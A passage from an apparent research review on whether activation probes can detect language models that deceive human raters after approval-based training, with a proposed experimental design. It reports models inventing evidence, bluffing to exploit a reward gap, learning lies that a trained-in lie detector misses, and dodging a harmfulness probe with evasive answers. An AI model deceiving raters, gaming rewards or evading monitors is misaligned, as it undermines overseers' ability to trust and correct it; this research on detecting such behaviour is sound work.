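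A rough calculation suggests the effect could be large. Suppose a probe is perfect on the 12% of questions that the shortened story can settle and no better than chance on the rest. If we pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random, there is a 77% chance that both come from the other 88% of questions. The probe ranks half of these pairs and all other pairs correctly, so its AUROC is only about 0.61, even if it detects lies perfectly.

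The inference applies less to the programming task, where about two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete. Wen and colleagues also give correct and incorrect programs as their example of what the probe scored, so the missing stories may have had little to do with the reported result. But the programming model may still have been unable to detect its own errors because the problems were too hard for it. The released pre-RLHF version solved only 35% of them when Chandna and colleagues tested it.

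The reading policy gives the same letter to nearly every question, but its activations could still contain information about the right answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a balanced test, and so got exactly half right. A probe on its activations separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.964. However, that model had the premises it needed in its input, whereas the reading policy usually did not have the relevant part of the story.

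### Asking a model about its own inventions

Wei and colleagues used questions instead of a probe to find out whether their prosecutor models recognised when they were inventing evidence. They call it deception when a model presents a claim it recognises as unsupported, and hallucination when the model takes the claim for real evidence.

They collected invented claims from before, midway through and after 100 steps of training, and asked the models from each stage whether the claims were true. One case concerned a man accused of murder during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804. The prosecutor had claimed that nobody reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing. In one version of the test, the model received the evidence and judged the claim. In the other, the model was placed back in the middle of the trial, where the judge interrupted and required a truthful answer.

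Three patterns emerged for both sizes of model:

- Inventions from later in training were easier to recognise.
- Models from later in training were worse at recognising the same inventions.
- Models made more mistakes when they answered as the prosecutor than when they judged the claim outside the trial.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the inventions come from both deception and hallucination. The evidence that training made the models less able to recognise inventions is weaker than it looks. Every claim in this test was false, so a model that had merely become more inclined to answer "true" would show the same decline. Answers given as prosecutor are also hard to interpret, since a model trained to win the trial might keep lying to the judge.

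Further training made the models almost perfect at recognising invented claims but barely changed their use of forbidden tactics. An internal detector would be most useful here, because the model can recognise a false claim that the juror cannot check.

An experiment that compares internal signals with ratings must therefore show that the model knows the right answer. Otherwise, a failed probe could mean that the model hid its knowledge, that the probe couldn't detect that knowledge, or that the model was mistaken. Mistaken beliefs also limit what internal signals could do in training, because even a probe that reads a model's beliefs perfectly will approve a wrong answer that the model believes.

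### Why a probe can miss what a model knows

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, met this requirement with logic puzzles. A model received some facts and rules and had to decide whether a further statement followed from them. Answering that it did earned a fixed reward, even without a valid proof. Answering that it did not earned a larger reward, but only if the model also listed everything that did follow and a checker accepted the list. One model's lists were valid 77% of the time, so on average it earned more by bluffing, or claiming that the statement followed without a valid proof, whenever the reward for a valid list was less than about 1.3 times the reward for a bluff.

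Before training, this model correctly identified about 99% of the statements that did not follow. In each of ten training runs, it came to claim that most or all of them did. A probe fitted before training still separated the two kinds of puzzle in all ten resulting models, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99, so the models still represented the difference. But the scores of the puzzles on which the models bluffed had all shifted towards "true". A developer who relied on the probe's original cutoff would have missed 55% to 98% of the bluffs, depending on the model.

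This is good evidence that training on a reward can lead a model to give answers it represents as false. However, the bluff was a bare verdict that exploited a known gap in the reward, and the model didn't have to persuade anyone with an argument.

A probe can also learn to track something other than the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models to report a secret value, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. One model lied to the rival in every test. A probe fitted only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, while one fitted on both kinds reached 1.000. The true value and the expected answer are the same with an ally but opposite with a rival, so the first probe could have learned either. If it had learned the expected answer, it would rank the true values backwards in conversations with the rival.

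The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and the secret value was written in the model's instructions, so the probe may have been detecting a copy of it. The result still shows that a very poor score doesn't prove the truth is missing. In a persuasion experiment, the same confusion would arise if the right answers used to fit the probe were also the better-argued ones.

Probes often fail on kinds of falsehood they weren't trained on. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a truthfulness probe that reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on but only 0.434 on made-up citations, where no layer of the model gave more than 0.528. The paper explicitly does not conclude that the model lacks an internal signal. Wen and colleagues' result should be read with the same caution, particularly if their detector, like the original, was trained on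 a question about being helpful.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Training for approval makes wrong answers more plausible, so the arguments that mislead raters could also mislead a probe with this weakness.

### An experiment that would compare probes with raters

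These results suggest how to design a fair comparison:

1. Choose questions with gold labels, and give the policy the full text it needs.
2. Before training, ask the policy each question several times, with different wording and with the options swapped. Carro and colleagues established their debaters' views in a similar way in 2025. Sort the questions into those it reliably gets right and those it doesn't, and remove the text to check that it can't guess the answers without it.
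3. Fit a probe on strong and weak arguments for both right and wrong answers, so that truth does not coincide with good writing, a particular letter or an instruction to lie. Keep an unchanged copy.
4. Train the policy on raters' approval, without telling it to deceive anyone.
5. Ask the trained policy the same questions directly, outside the task, to see whether it still knows the answers.
6. Have people judge the new answers without knowing which model wrote them. Score the same answers with the old probe and with a new one fitted to the trained policy, using separate questions.

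If raters state their confidence, researchers can use it as a score to calculate the raters' AUROC and compare it with the probe's. Researchers can also set the probe's cutoff so that it rejects as many correct answers as the raters do, then compare how many wrong answers each approves.

Several controls are necessary. A model with planted deception would show whether the probe works at all. A policy trained on gold labels would show whether the probe reacts to any reinforcement learning. A classifier that reads only the text would show whether the activations add anything. Researchers could also run the probe with the story removed or swapped for another, as *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* did with its premises. If the probe does just as well after that change, it is reacting to the wording of the answer.

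The table shows how to interpret results for wrong answers that raters approved, on questions the model could answer before training.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The old probe catches them and the text classifier does not | The activations hold a usable signal that raters lack |
| The probe and the text classifier both catch them | The clue is in the wording, so a better reader could find it |
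| Only the new probe catches them | The knowledge survived training, but the old detector no longer reads it properly |
| Both probes fail, but the model answers correctly when asked directly | The model has the knowledge, but these probes can't read it while the model is arguing |
| Both probes fail, and the model repeats the wrong answer when asked directly | Training may have changed what the model treats as true, or taught it to give the wrong answer everywhere |

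The questions that the model could not answer are also useful. If a probe works on the questions the model could answer but fails on these, the model's ignorance becomes a much better explanation for failures like the one in 2024.

The main practical difficulty is finding enough errors. A model that can answer a question correctly will usually do so, because raters tend to approve correct answers. If it can answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and gets 5% of those wrong after training, researchers have only 30 errors for testing the probe. They would need thousands of questions, or raters with so little information that they reward persuasive wrong answers.

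### How close existing tests come

Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Wen and colleagues came close, since they had both human verdicts and a probe, but they reported the two separately and did not establish what the model knew.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes can tell arguments for right answers from arguments for wrong ones. Six small models argued for both kinds of answer to multiple-choice questions, mostly on subjects such as philosophy, law and nutrition. Another model had first rated how persuasively someone could argue for each option, to filter out unsuitable questions. The probes used the activations at the end of the text. Their accuracy was no better than chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70% to 80% for those with 7 billion or more. For versions trained to reason at length, it exceeded 90%.

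One explanation is that larger models know the right answer more often and also follow instructions to argue for a wrong one more reliably. These arguments were intended sophistry, because the prompt asked for them, and Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on that prompt. No human raters judged the arguments, so the study can't show whether the probe would have caught the ones that mislead raters.

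### Lie detectors as part of the reward

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a detector influences training. The model's instructions always contained the truth. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children. An executive asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the model can admit the incident or deny it.

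The researchers trained a probe on 5% of their 65,000 examples and used it to help label the rest. The simulated raters had a fixed preference for lies they didn't notice. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, an average lie scores 2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*. Lying at random therefore scores lower than honesty once the detector catches more than a third of lies.

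With a detector that caught 57% of lies, however, 93% of the trained model's answers were lies. An average lie would have earned only about 0.3 points, so the model must have learned to tell the kinds of lie the detector missed. It did so through its wording, because the detector always read the original model's activations. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the answers were lies.

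Those results come from a training method that lets the model try new answers and learn from their scores. A method that learns only from a fixed set of answers kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the model had less chance to discover what the detector missed. Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point also helped. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, and keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

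Many of the evasive answers still received higher lie scores than truthful ones, so a lower cutoff could have caught them, though with more false alarms. Similarly, in the logic puzzles, the order of the scores was still informative after the cutoff had stopped working.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only signal for changing a model's behaviour. With a fixed probe, the model shifted its activations to the side the probe approved but kept the unwanted behaviour. Behaviour improved when the researchers updated the probe on the model's latest activations after each training step. In the honesty experiment, Qwen3-14B became less likely to contradict its stated beliefs under pressure, and a newly fitted probe could still detect dishonesty after training.

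The pressure in that test came from prompts, such as a request for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, and not from earlier training to win over raters. In a parallel experiment on harmful requests, the trained model satisfied a probe in an unexpected way. It rarely refused outright, and when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe for "bomb" chicken fajitas. An honesty probe might similarly miss arguments that contain no false statement but omit the evidence a rater needs.
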